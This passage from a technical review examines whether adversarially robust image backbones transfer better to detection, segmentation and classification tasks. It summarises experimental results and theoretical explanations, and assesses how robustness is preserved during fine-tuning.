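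Part of the gain in detection may come from how the backbone was retrained. Li and colleagues recommend using a robust backbone and training it at a tenth of the usual learning rate to protect its features. They varied these choices separately on VOC with Faster R-CNN. With stochastic gradient descent and the full learning rate, AP50 on ordinary images was 44.6 for a standard ImageNet backbone and 64.7 for a robust one. With AdamW, another optimiser, the scores were 48.4 and 54.2. A standard backbone first trained for ordinary detection on VOC also reached 54.2 with AdamW. The robust backbone's advantage on ordinary images thus ranged from zero to 20 points. The full recipe reached 69.7, against 80.4 for ordinary training, but the comparison does not include a standard backbone with the reduced learning rate.

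In segmentation, longer training removed most of the difference between standard and robust backbones. On VOC, UperNet with a standard ConvNeXt-T reached 75.5 mIoU on ordinary images and 64.8 on attacked ones after 300 epochs. With the robust backbone, it reached 75.2 and 64.9 after 50 epochs. The main benefit of the robust backbone was therefore a sixfold reduction in training time, not counting the pretraining of the robust classifier. In detection, however, Li and colleagues found that detectors with standard backbones remained well behind those with robust ones even after ten times more adversarial training on VOC.

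Croce and colleagues also tried weaker adversarial training, with two attack steps instead of five. With the standard backbone, this produced no real robustness (attacked mIoU was at or near zero), so the result was much like an ordinary segmentation model. It scored 77.4 mIoU on unattacked VOC images and 36.4 on ADE20K, ahead of the robust backbone's 75.9 and 34.7. The models with robust backbones did learn to resist attacks, with attacked mIoU of 60.8 on VOC and 15.1 on ADE20K, but this probably lowered their scores on unattacked images. The comparison is therefore only indirect evidence against robust backbones for ordinary segmentation.

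### Small objects and better robust backbones

COCO reports AP separately for small, medium and large objects, which gives a rough check on whether robust features lack fine detail. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the robust backbone raised Faster R-CNN's ordinary AP by 8.8 points on large objects but only 1.9 on small ones. FCOS gained 11.3 points on large objects and 3.9 on small ones, and DN-DETR gained 4.9 and 1.8. If robust features are coarse, they should help less with small objects, as they did here. But small objects also had much lower AP to begin with, and DN-DETR's proportional gain was larger on small objects than on large ones.

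The quality of the adversarial pretraining also matters. Li and colleagues compared two robust versions of ConvNeXt-T from different research groups. One classified 48.8% of ImageNet images correctly under attack and the other 44.4%. The more robust one gave higher ordinary AP in all three detectors, by 1.7 points in Faster R-CNN, 1.8 in FCOS and 0.3 in DN-DETR. The two models may also differ in ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so greater robustness is not the only possible cause.

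Newer detection research often uses a robust backbone without testing that choice. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start from one to train detectors against printed patches and clothing patterns that hide a person from a camera. Their person detector reached an AP of 60.2 and 56.4 against two clothing attacks, but they were testing a new form of adversarial training, not the choice of backbone. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* instead builds detectors on features from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and reports resistance to attacks on class labels and box positions without adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tests frozen backbones on detection and segmentation, but compares pretraining objectives. For detectors trained only on ordinary images, Salman and colleagues' 2020 experiments still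 appear to be the broadest direct comparison of standard and robust backbones.

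## Explanations of why robust features can transfer better

Salman and colleagues call the reason robust networks transfer well an open problem, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write that it is so far unknown. The proposed explanations range from theorems about linear models to experiments with noisy, blurred and painted pictures. A good explanation must also account for the failures, since large perturbation budgets help on small images that have been enlarged but hurt on most sharp photographs.

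### Learning from the strongest signals

Deng and colleagues prove that in a simple linear model, adversarial pretraining can give better features even when it lowers accuracy on the source tasks. The model has T source tasks, each with two classes labelled +1 and −1. An input from task t has the form

$$x = \eta + y\,\mu_t,\qquad \mu_t = B a_t$$

Here η is random noise, y is the label and μₜ is the task's signal, the direction in which the two classes differ. Inputs have p dimensions, but all the signals, including the target task's, lie in a shared subspace with only r dimensions. The columns of the matrix B span this subspace, and the r numbers in aₜ give the direction and strength of the signal within it. Pretraining aims to find this subspace. A learner who knows it can ignore everything outside it, which removes most of the noise, and then needs few examples of the target task.

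For each source task, the learner chooses a weight vector β of length at most 1 to minimize the average of the loss −y⟨β, x⟩ over the training examples. This average equals −⟨β, μ̂ₜ⟩, where μ̂ₜ is the average of y·x and estimates the signal, so the best β is the unit vector along μ̂ₜ. The learner then uses a singular value decomposition to find the r directions that best fit the β vectors from all T tasks, and these directions become the frozen features.

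Now suppose an adversary may add a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε to every input. The most damaging one pushes directly against β and raises the loss by ε‖β‖₂, whatever the input. Training therefore minimises

$$-\langle \beta,\hat\mu_t\rangle + \varepsilon\lVert\beta\rVert_2$$

If β points along μ̂ₜ and has length c, the loss equals −c(‖μ̂ₜ‖₂ − ε). When the estimated signal ‖μ̂ₜ‖₂ is larger than ε, the best length is still 1, so the attack doesn't change the best β. When the signal is smaller than ε, any nonzero β makes the loss positive, so the best choice is β = 0 and the task drops out of the decomposition.

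Suppose inputs have two dimensions and the shared subspace is the horizontal axis. One task has a signal of (4, 0), another has a signal of (0.5, 0), and sampling noise adds 0.3 to the vertical component of both estimates. The estimates (4, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) tilt away from the axis by 4.3° and 31.0°, respectively.

- **Standard training** gives both tasks a β of length 1, so the decomposition picks the direction halfway between them, which is off by 17.6°.
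- **With ε = 1**, the weak task drops out because its estimate has a length of only 0.58, and the error falls to 4.3°.
- **With ε = 5**, both tasks drop out and nothing is left to transfer.

If the target task has a signal of (2, 0) and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the better feature raises the best possible accuracy from 97.2% to 97.7%.

An ℓ∞ adversary instead adds ε‖β‖₁, ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The solution moves every coordinate of μ̂ₜ towards zero by ε, sets those smaller than ε to zero, and rescales the result to length 1. If the true signal is (1, −0.8, 0, 0, 0) and the estimate is (1, −0.8, 0.15, −0.1, 0.2), standard training follows the estimate, which is 11.9° from the true signal. With ε = 0.25, β is proportional to (0.75, −0.55, 0, 0, 0), which is only 2.4° off. But if the 0.2 in the last coordinate had been real signal, adversarial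 training would have removed it too. Large budgets may similarly remove useful fine detail from photographs.

### When the selection helps

The theorem for ℓ2 attacks needs source tasks of unequal difficulty. A fixed share of them must have strong signals, of at least order α_T, a quantity that grows with the number of tasks, while the rest have signals of constant strength. The strong tasks must also cover every direction of the shared subspace on their own. The budget then has to fall between the two groups:

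$$\max_{\text{weak}}\lVert a_t\rVert + c\sqrt{\tfrac{p\log T}{n}}\;\le\;\varepsilon\;\le\;\min_{\text{strong}}\lVert a_t\rVert - c\sqrt{\tfrac{p\log T}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of examples in the smallest source task and c is a constant. The square-root terms account for sampling error. Under these conditions, the upper bound on the error in the subspace is smaller than the bound for standard training by a factor of α_T.

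The theorem for ℓ∞ attacks assumes sparse signals, in which only about s of the p coordinates are nonzero. The attack budget ε must exceed a constant times √(log p / n) to remove coordinates that contain only sampling noise. The main error term then falls from r√(p/(nT)) to r√(s²/(nT)), apart from a logarithmic factor. This helps only if s is much smaller than √p, which is about 388 for a full-size colour image. The theorem gives no upper limit for ε, but there must be one, because an ε larger than every coordinate would set all the weights to zero.

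Without unequal or sparse signals, adversarial training brings no real gain. Deng and colleagues show that, in that case, standard training is already within a factor of about √r of the best error any method can guarantee, and they treat r as a small constant. With ℓ2 attacks and equally strong signals, this is because an attack budget below the signal strength has no effect, and one above it removes every task.

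Both theorems compare upper bounds on the error, so they do not prove that standard training does worse. In the ℓ2 example, standard training does badly because it scales every β to length 1, so the weak task counts as much as the strong one. Applying the decomposition to the estimates at their original lengths would be a simpler remedy than adversarial training, and the error would be almost as small, at 4.8°.

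Deep networks differ greatly from this model. In the model, an ℓ2 budget either leaves a task unchanged or deletes it, and the worst perturbation depends only on the label, whereas in a deep network it varies from image to image. ImageNet is also a single task with 1,000 classes. One could treat the classes as separate tasks of unequal difficulty, but Deng and colleagues do not test whether robust networks learn their features mainly from the easy ones. The theorems show that selecting strong signals can improve transfer, but not that this happens on ImageNet.

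*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) finds another kind of selection in two-layer networks. With adversarial pretraining, each hidden unit tends to learn only one or a few features, which is called feature purification. This occurs both in pretraining with labels and in contrastive learning. The result explains why a network can remain robust after ordinary training on a new task, but it does not imply that the network will be more accurate on unattacked images.

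### Does more source data close the gap?

If robust features transfer better because sampling noise affects them less, their advantage should shrink as the source data grows. In the bounds of Deng and colleagues, ten times as much data reduces the pretraining error by a factor of about 3.2 for both standard and adversarial training, so the difference between the two errors shrinks by the same factor.

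Their experiment with pseudo-labels allows a rough check. A standard network trained on a tenth of ImageNet, with 44.0% accuracy, predicted these labels for most of the dataset. They then pretrained standard and robust networks on the labelled tenth plus two, five or nine times as many pseudo-labelled images. The table shows the robust network's lead in percentage points, with a budget of 1 and only the last layer retrained.

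| Target dataset | No pseudo-labels | 2 times | 5 times | 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +11.6 | +12.3 | +12.8 | +11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | +9.8 | +11.9 | +10.4 | +9.0 |
| Flowers | +6.2 | +3.2 | +4.6 | +3.6 |
| Pets | +4.7 | +8.2 | +10.5 | +10.6 |
| Aircraft | +3.9 | +3.3 | +6.1 | +4.6 |
| Food | +2.1 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 |

Flowers was the only dataset where the lead clearly shrank, and on Pets it more than doubled. This suggests that sampling noise is not the main reason for the advantage. The check is rough because it measures accuracy rather than the error the theorems describe, and because many of the added labels were wrong. The theorem for pseudo-labels assumes signals so strong that almost all the predicted labels are correct.

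The theory did correctly predict that the two methods would work well together. On all six datasets, the robust network with the most pseudo-labels had the highest accuracy in the comparison. The wrong labels did little harm. On CIFAR-10, at the best budget, accuracy was only 1.5 points lower with pseudo-labels than with the true labels for all of ImageNet. The standard network trained with pseudo-labels even transferred better than the one trained with all the true labels.

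### Less sensitivity to the input

Terzi and colleagues start from how strongly a network's features respond to small changes in the image. They describe this with a sensitivity matrix S, which is the Fisher information of the features about the input. If a small perturbation δ changes the image, the distribution of the features changes by about ½δᵀSδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The worst perturbation of length ε points in the most sensitive direction, while random Gaussian noise of about the same length spreads over all directions:

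$$\text{adversarial: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(S)\qquad\qquad \text{Gaussian: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}$$

Here λ_max(S) is the largest eigenvalue of S, tr(S) is the sum of all its eigenvalues and d is the number of pixel values. Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on the greatest sensitivity, while training with noise penalises only the average sensitivity.

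The largest eigenvalue of S can be much larger than the average. If S has an eigenvalue of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 150,527, the average is only about 1.0007. Training with noise would hardly reduce the network's sensitivity in the one direction where it is fragile.

For a simple logistic classifier, this penalty shrinks the weights. Terzi and colleagues trained networks with different budgets to see whether the same happens in deep learning, and found that the weights shrank only when ε was above 1. They suggest that small and large budgets may work differently. If so, a single mechanism might not explain both the small gains from tiny budgets and the large gains on CIFAR at ε = 3.

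### Features that are invertible but carry less usable information

Robust features retain enough information about a photograph to reconstruct a recognisable picture from them, even if the photograph is unlike the training data. This is surprising because we might expect a network that responds less to its input to retain less information about it. It also appears to conflict with the information bottleneck theory, which says that a classifier generalises well when its features discard whatever the task does not need.

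Terzi and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing the information in the features from effective information, the part that remains after a little noise is added. For example, if a feature is z = a·x, dividing z by a recovers x exactly, however small a is. But if noise is added to z, and both x and the noise are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, z carries 3.3 bits of information about x when a is 10 and only 0.007 bits when a is 0.1.

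In a deep network, the noise represents the random fluctuations of the weights during training. Adversarial training reduces sensitivity and therefore effective information, much as shrinking *a* does in the example. The features remain invertible because image reconstruction uses the final weights, without the noise.

Terzi and colleagues also estimated that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 stores less information in its weights as ε grows. They expect features that depend less on the source data to work better when the data changes. They also argue that robust features retain details irrelevant to the source task, which a new last layer can use for another task. This would explain why their robust networks did best on targets unlike the source data, although rankings of dataset distance differ for ImageNet.

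The theory provides no way to predict, before adaptation, whether a target task will gain more from the retained details than it loses from lower effective information. One result from the same work also suggests that standard networks keep much of the supposedly missing information. Retraining only the last layers of a standard ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR-100 gave 55.60% on house numbers, and also retraining all its normalisation layers gave 91.12%.

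The evidence on how robust networks arrange their features is also mixed. When Terzi and colleagues plotted the features of ResNet-18 networks, the classes overlapped more as ε grew, which they take as a sign of more general features. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) studies neural collapse, in which the features of all images in a class gather around the class average. It reports severe collapse after adversarial training and none after TRADES, a variant that explicitly penalises changes in the network's output. Terzi and colleagues use the TRADES form of the objective in their argument, so they treat as equivalent two methods that can arrange the classes very differently.

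Tightly clustered classes don't necessarily make transfer worse, either. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) finds that this clustering, called neural collapse, extends to new classes if the source task has many classes and many images of each. A new last layer can then learn them from a few examples. So more overlap between classes doesn't reliably indicate better features.

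### Random noise and one-step attacks

If lower sensitivity improves transfer, training with Gaussian noise should help, but less than training with adversarial perturbations. Utrera and colleagues found results that fit this prediction. Training with random noise gave part of the gain from training with twenty attack steps, and training with a single step gave most of it.

Noise also reduced ImageNet accuracy far less. The standard model reached 76.13%, the noise model 74.02%, the one-step model 60.29% and the twenty-step model 57.90%.

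However, Utrera and colleagues trained the noise and one-step models themselves and downloaded the other two, so differences in training recipe may account for some of the gaps. They also don't report how robust the one-step model is to stronger attacks. One-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, which leaves a network with almost no robustness to such attacks. If that happened here, something other than robustness would have to explain why the one-step model transfers well.

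Aggarwal and colleagues found a larger benefit from noise, which gave about 90% of the improvement that adversarial training did on their digit tasks. Image size may explain the difference. In the sensitivity formulas, the Gaussian penalty averages over all pixel values, so noise becomes less effective as images get larger, and digit images have far fewer values than ImageNet photographs. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments differ in many other ways. Training with noise on the same photographs at several resolutions would test it directly.

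### Regularisation instead of robustness

In *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that regularisation rather than robustness improves transfer, and that robustness is a side effect. Regularisation is any restriction that stops a network from fitting its training data too freely. The terms ε‖β‖₂ and ε‖β‖₁ in the linear model are common examples. Xu and colleagues point out that the proof by Deng and colleagues implicitly depends on regularisation.

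They first construct a case in which robustness is irrelevant to transfer. All real inputs lie on a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. Accuracy on both the source and target tasks depends only on the network's behaviour on that surface, but an adversary can move an input off it. Changing the network's behaviour only off the surface could therefore make it more or less robust without affecting transfer.

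In the same setting, they study a learner that fits the source task while keeping the average size of its outputs within a limit c. The effect is easier to see if each function is replaced with a single number. Suppose the correct answer for the source task is 4, and the error is the distance from the correct answer.

| Correct answer for target task | Limit | Learned answer | Source error | Target error | Target error minus source error |
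|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | None | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Xu and colleagues prove that a tighter limit never increases the difference in the last column. They then extend the idea to networks with a retrained last layer. They bound the difference by its largest value over all the feature extractors that training could produce. Stronger regularisation leaves fewer possible extractors, so the bound can't rise.

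However, someone adapting a network cares about the target error, not how much it differs from the source error. When the correct target answer is 6, the limit doubles the target error, and the difference stays the same only because the source error rises by the same amount. The theorem therefore does not guarantee higher accuracy on the target task. It is compatible with both the gains and the losses of robust models, so it can't be used to predict which will occur.

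Xu and colleagues transferred networks from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to SVHN. They report that penalties on the weights and some kinds of data augmentation changed transfer accuracy, and that in several cases the more robust networks transferred worse. The finding that noise improves features while penalizing sensitivity much less also fits their view.

But some kinds of regularisation hurt transfer. Kornblith and colleagues found that dropout and label smoothing made frozen ImageNet features transfer worse. Both act at the end of the network, while the theory of Xu and colleagues is about restricting the layers that compute the features. To be useful, the theory would have to specify which restrictions on those layers help.

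### Shapes and low frequencies

Standard ImageNet networks rely more on texture than on shape, whereas people rely more on shape. Utrera and colleagues argue that adversarial training moves a network towards shape, which would help on tasks such as reading digits, where texture matters little.

They tested this on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with painted textures. Without adaptation, the robust model classified 20.1% of the images correctly and the standard model 11.4%. After fine-tuning on stylised images, they scored 64.2% and 36.1%. It is unclear how much of each network they retrained, because they mention only the last layer in the text but three blocks in the table's caption. If they retrained only the last layer, the 28-point lead is stronger evidence about the pretrained features. Either way, the test keeps ImageNet's classes, so it measures tolerance of new textures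 more than transfer to a new task.

Robust models tend to rely more on shape, but training a network on images with their textures replaced does not make it robust by itself. Utrera and colleagues tested three ResNet-50 models that had no adversarial training, using a three-step attack with a perturbation budget of 3/16. The model trained on ordinary ImageNet classified 34.7% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 25.5% for the model trained only on these stylised images and 38.5% for the model trained on both kinds.

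Networks trained on stylised images to encourage a preference for shape transferred worse than robust ones in every comparison by Salman and colleagues, so that preference is not enough to explain the advantage. It could still contribute, because stylising images also changes their colours and makes them look less like photographs, which may harm the features in other ways.

Results on DTD, the texture dataset, are mixed as well. With fixed features and a budget of 3, the robust ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues did worse than the standard one on the original images, and its lead on the shrunken images was the smallest of the twelve datasets. Both results suggest that robust features capture textures relatively poorly. But after full retraining on the shrunken images, the robust model's lead on DTD was the second largest.

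Robust networks may instead depend more on low frequencies, the patterns that change slowly across an image. This would fit the robust network's 4.6-point lead on the low-resolution and filtered Caltech-101 images of Utrera and colleagues. They give no scores for the unaltered images, but Salman and colleagues found that a fully retrained robust ResNet-50 with the same budget did slightly worse on those than a standard one. Removing detail therefore probably turned a small deficit into a lead.

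Low frequencies are distinct from shapes, since a blurred picture keeps broad patches of colour as well as rough outlines, and a sharp outline contains many high frequencies. A frequency-based explanation fits the overall pattern better than a shape-based one because it covers both the gains on enlarged images and the losses on sharp photographs. It explains less well why digits gain more than CIFAR images of similar size.

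Utrera and colleagues propose, as future work, an experiment that could separate the effect of frequency from that of robustness. It would limit which frequencies the network may use during pretraining, instead of limiting the size of the perturbation in pixels. If such a network transferred as well as a robust one without being robust, reliance on low frequencies would be enough to explain the better transfer.

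### Which training images influence a prediction

Utrera and colleagues also looked at which training images most affect a network's answers after adaptation. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more in training. It equals

$$-\,g_{\text{train}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_{\text{test}}$$

Each g is the gradient of the loss on one image with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. H accounts for how changing the weights would increase the loss on the other training images.

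One study adapted a robust and a standard model to the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images by retraining the last three blocks, then found the most influential training image for each test image. The two images had the same label in 78.6% of cases for the robust model and 55.1% for the standard model. At least three of the five most influential images shared the test image's label in 77.3% of cases for the robust model and 53.8% for the standard model. In one example, the most influential image for a blue car was a similar blue car in the robust model and a red truck in the standard model.

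The robust model was only 3.8 points more accurate with this amount of data, and that alone cannot easily explain a gap of more than 23 points. Utrera and colleagues conclude that the robust model learns as people do, by associating an image with similar examples. The percentages support a narrower conclusion, because they measure only whether the labels match, and two pictures with the same label, such as two cars, can look very different. The evidence that the influential images look similar comes from a handful of examples.

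The estimates may also be unreliable. H is not invertible here, so Utrera and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse that kept every singular value above 10⁻²⁰. The inverses of such tiny values are enormous, so directions in which the loss is almost flat could dominate the result. One could check a sample of the estimates by removing the supposedly influential images and retraining.

Even accurate estimates would not show why the robust model transfers better. Features that separate the classes well could produce both higher accuracy and influential images with matching labels, whether or not those features resemble human perception. The idea that robust features do resemble human perception has also not been tested directly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that the evidence for it is mostly visualisations, and call for extensive experiments with human subjects. To connect the results of such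 experiments with transfer, researchers would also need networks with similar ImageNet accuracy and robustness whose features differ in how closely they match human judgements.

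## Whether robustness itself survives transfer

Some researchers value robust pretraining mainly because the adapted network may still resist attacks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* uses the term "robust foundation model" for a network that passes on its robustness this way. On this view, some loss of ordinary accuracy is acceptable, such as the two to four points that Shafahi and colleagues lost on CIFAR.

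Judging that trade-off requires each network's accuracy on unattacked images and on attacked ones. The tables below give both as percentages, with unattacked accuracy first.

### Why freezing the backbone preserves robustness

Let h(x) be the features of image x and wᵢ the last layer's weights for class i. A perturbation δ can change the difference between the scores of classes i and j by at most

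$$\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert_2\cdot s,\qquad s=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\lVert h(x+\delta)-h(x)\rVert_2$$

Suppose class i leads by 3, the weight difference has length 2 and s is 1. An attacker can then reduce the lead by at most 2, so the prediction holds. If s were 2, the attacker might be able to reduce the lead by 4 and change the prediction.

Adversarial pretraining tends to make s small, and freezing the backbone keeps s unchanged. Retraining the whole network on ordinary images can change h, and the ordinary loss does not limit s. If fragile patterns help predict the new labels, the network can learn them again.

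Freezing the pretrained layers does not preserve all the robustness. The new last layer may have larger weights or use features that the ImageNet classifier ignored. The differences between 1,000 class scores depend on at most 999 of the 2,048 directions in a ResNet-50's feature space. Adversarial training on ImageNet puts no direct limit on how far an attack can move the features in the other 1,049 directions.

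### Ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) measured how much robustness each way of adapting a network preserves. They used two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, both adversarially pretrained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They trained each one on the target task with either ordinary images or images perturbed by a seven-step attack, and tested it with a ten-step attack. The attacks in fine-tuning and testing had a budget of 8/255, twice that of pretraining.

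| Network and target | Retrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 90.33 / 21.91 | 84.16 / 37.30 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | Whole network | 98.66 / 0.92 | 93.02 / 59.12 |
| Swin, Caltech-256 | Last layer | 85.01 / 47.10 | 81.79 / 54.47 |
| Swin, Caltech-256 | Whole network | 87.89 / 0.16 | 77.35 / 49.13 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 89.57 / 19.87 | 84.42 / 35.81 |
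| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Whole network | 97.58 / 9.57 | 89.32 / 51.62 |
| ViT, Caltech-256 | Last layer | 82.85 / 32.72 | 79.35 / 48.22 |
| ViT, Caltech-256 | Whole network | 80.02 / 6.41 | 71.01 / 36.68 |

Retraining the whole Swin network with ordinary fine-tuning removed nearly all its robustness. On Caltech-256, freezing the backbone preserved 47% accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on unattacked images by only 2.9 points. On CIFAR-10, freezing it preserved less accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 8.3 points. ImageNet features probably need less adjustment to fit Caltech-256's sharp photographs than to fit CIFAR-10's images.

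Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a useful option between these extremes. It keeps the pretrained weights frozen and adds small trainable matrices to the attention layers. With LoRA and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the ViT reached 97.80% accuracy on unattacked images and 21.58% on attacked ones, both higher than with the frozen backbone. On Caltech-256, though, LoRA's accuracy on attacked images was only 6.49%.

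Adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack in every row and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 to 11 points. Retraining the whole network gave better results on both measures for CIFAR-10, while retraining only the last layer was better on both for Caltech-256.

Hua and colleagues propose comparing the last-layer and whole-network methods under ordinary training, which takes little compute, to predict which will work better. The better the last-layer method does in this comparison, the better it tends to do under attack after adversarial training, with a correlation of 0.896. This figure is less certain than it looks because it comes from 51 networks on only five datasets, and the researchers paired the same networks repeatedly to get more data points.

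### Does adversarial fine-tuning need a robust starting point?

A standard pretrained network might work as well as a robust one if the user is going to fine-tune adversarially anyway. Hua and colleagues tested this with a standard ImageNet network and, for ViT, with CLIP, a model pretrained on a much larger collection of captioned images. All the results below use adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255.

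| Network and target | Retrained | Standard ImageNet | CLIP | Robust ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 52.99 / 0.21 | 74.88 / 0.00 | 84.42 / 35.81 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Whole network | 87.91 / 50.45 | 78.53 / 45.26 | 89.32 / 51.62 |
| ViT, Caltech-256 | Last layer | 53.80 / 0.50 | 26.06 / 0.54 | 79.35 / 48.22 |
| ViT, Caltech-256 | Whole network | 52.82 / 25.91 | 37.16 / 5.29 | 71.01 / 36.68 |
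| Swin, CIFAR-10 | Whole network | 87.54 / 51.79 | – | 93.02 / 59.12 |
| Swin, Caltech-256 | Whole network | 62.71 / 34.77 | – | 77.35 / 49.13 |

They conclude that a robust pretrained model is necessary. This is clearly right when the backbone is frozen, because a new last layer cannot repair fragile features. But the claim is too strong when the whole network is retrained on CIFAR-10, where the robust ViT was only 1.2 points more accurate under attack than the standard one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, against about 15,000 in their Caltech-256 split, so a network can learn more of its robustness from the target data.

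The training schedule matters too. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* found that a standard backbone may learn almost nothing for many epochs if it is trained on full-strength attacks from the start. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy on held-out images began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. To address this, the paper proposes starting with ordinary fine-tuning and then increasing the budget linearly to its target.

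| Standard backbone | Target | Fixed budget of 4/255 | Gradually increased budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Aircraft | 8.40 / 2.90 | 53.10 / 11.10 |
| ResNet-50 | Caltech-256 | 67.47 / 40.02 | 76.55 / 34.74 |
| ResNet-50 | Dogs | 57.05 / 19.80 | 69.11 / 15.94 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | Aircraft | 3.10 / 2.50 | 81.70 / 50.70 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | Caltech-256 | 61.76 / 42.13 | 81.19 / 52.68 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | Dogs | 23.90 / 11.33 | 70.85 / 25.85 |

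The CLIP network did much better with the schedule, so its poor results in Hua and colleagues' test may come partly from the fixed budget. The schedule consistently improved "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all attack strengths from zero to the target, but it did not always improve accuracy at full strength, as the ResNet-50 rows for Caltech-256 and Dogs show. The study compares only standard backbones, so it does not test whether a robust one would still do better with the same schedule.

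### Training the last layer first

Full retraining normally begins with a random last layer. This layer makes large errors at first, and correcting them can distort good features before the layer has learned to use them. Hua and colleagues therefore propose robust linear initialisation (RoLI), which first freezes the robust backbone and trains the last layer adversarially. It then trains the whole network adversarially, starting from those weights. The table gives their Swin results at 8/255 (CUB is a dataset of 200 bird species).

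| Target | Whole network, random last layer | Last layer only | Whole network, RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 94.18 / 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 / 35.62 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 76.25 / 37.38 |
| Caltech-256 | 77.35 / 49.13 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 83.78 / 55.42 |
| CUB | 70.83 / 31.55 | 69.88 / 24.56 | 74.28 / 32.03 |
| Dogs | 65.85 / 24.79 | 91.55 / 45.45 | 91.55 / 45.57 |
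| Average | 76.28 / 40.04 | 79.01 / 37.45 | 84.01 / 46.25 |

With full retraining, RoLI raised ordinary accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and accuracy under attack by 6.2. Across the four fine-tuning methods tested, the average gains were 3.88 and 2.44 points, respectively.

Much of the average gain comes from Dogs, where the second stage left accuracy on unattacked images at 91.55% and raised accuracy on attacked images by only 0.12 points. Hua and colleagues used a very low learning rate for this stage, a tenth of the one they used with a random last layer. The pretrained features already suited the Dogs images, which come from ImageNet. Without Dogs, the average gains from RoLI in full retraining are 3.2 and 2.6 points.

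The first stage of training can help even when it isn't adversarial. On Caltech-256, training the last layer on ordinary images and then the whole network adversarially gave 83.23% ordinary accuracy and 52.85% accuracy under attack. This achieved most of the gain in ordinary accuracy and more than half of the gain under attack, with only one round of compute-heavy adversarial training.

Inherited robustness also depends on the attack budget used in pretraining. Hua and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, to test networks transferred to Dogs. At a budget of 4/255, the same as in pretraining, retraining only the last layer kept 73.5% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for a method that also retrained the bias terms. At 8/255, the method that also retrained the bias terms did better, with 35.9% accuracy compared with 30.9%.

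### One-step attacks during fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning takes longer than ordinary fine-tuning because it requires generating attacks. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, report that retraining a Swin transformer on Caltech-256 took 2.3 hours with ordinary images and 13.5 hours with seven-step attacks. Freezing the backbone and training only the last layer with these attacks still took 12 hours.

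Replacing the seven attack steps in training with one cut the training time by about three quarters. One-step training from random weights often causes catastrophic overfitting, but here the networks stayed stable at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The table shows results for Swin with every weight retrained, tested against ten-step attacks.

| Target | Seven steps, 4/255 | One step, 4/255 | Seven steps, 8/255 | One step, 8/255 |
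|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 81.12 / 64.52 | 82.06 / 63.64 | 76.33 / 50.24 | 77.87 / 50.13 |
| Dogs | 69.11 / 39.28 | 70.72 / 41.25 | 65.28 / 24.48 | 66.75 / 23.82 |
| Flowers | 85.35 / 68.37 | 85.66 / 68.50 | 80.06 / 48.43 | 80.87 / 47.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.74 / 83.99 | 97.92 / 83.02 | 91.51 / 60.08 | 92.38 / 57.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.19 / 54.56 | 80.06 / 54.07 | 72.35 / 36.17 | 72.39 / 35.74 |

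Averaged over these datasets and four fine-tuning methods, one-step training lost 0.39 points under attack at 4/255 and 1.39 at 8/255, but gained 0.35 and 1.21 points on unattacked images. Tests with AutoAttack on Dogs and Flowers confirmed that the robustness was real, with average differences of at most half a point.

All of these networks started from robust ImageNet weights pretrained at 4/255, the same kind that Hua and colleagues used. The results therefore do not show that one-step fine-tuning is stable when it starts from an ordinary pretrained network. In Zhao and Bagchi's experiments, a ResNet-50 that started from random weights lost nearly all its robustness on Caltech-256, but that comparison changes the architecture as well as the starting point. Fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained Swin network in the same way would show whether the robust weights prevent the collapse.

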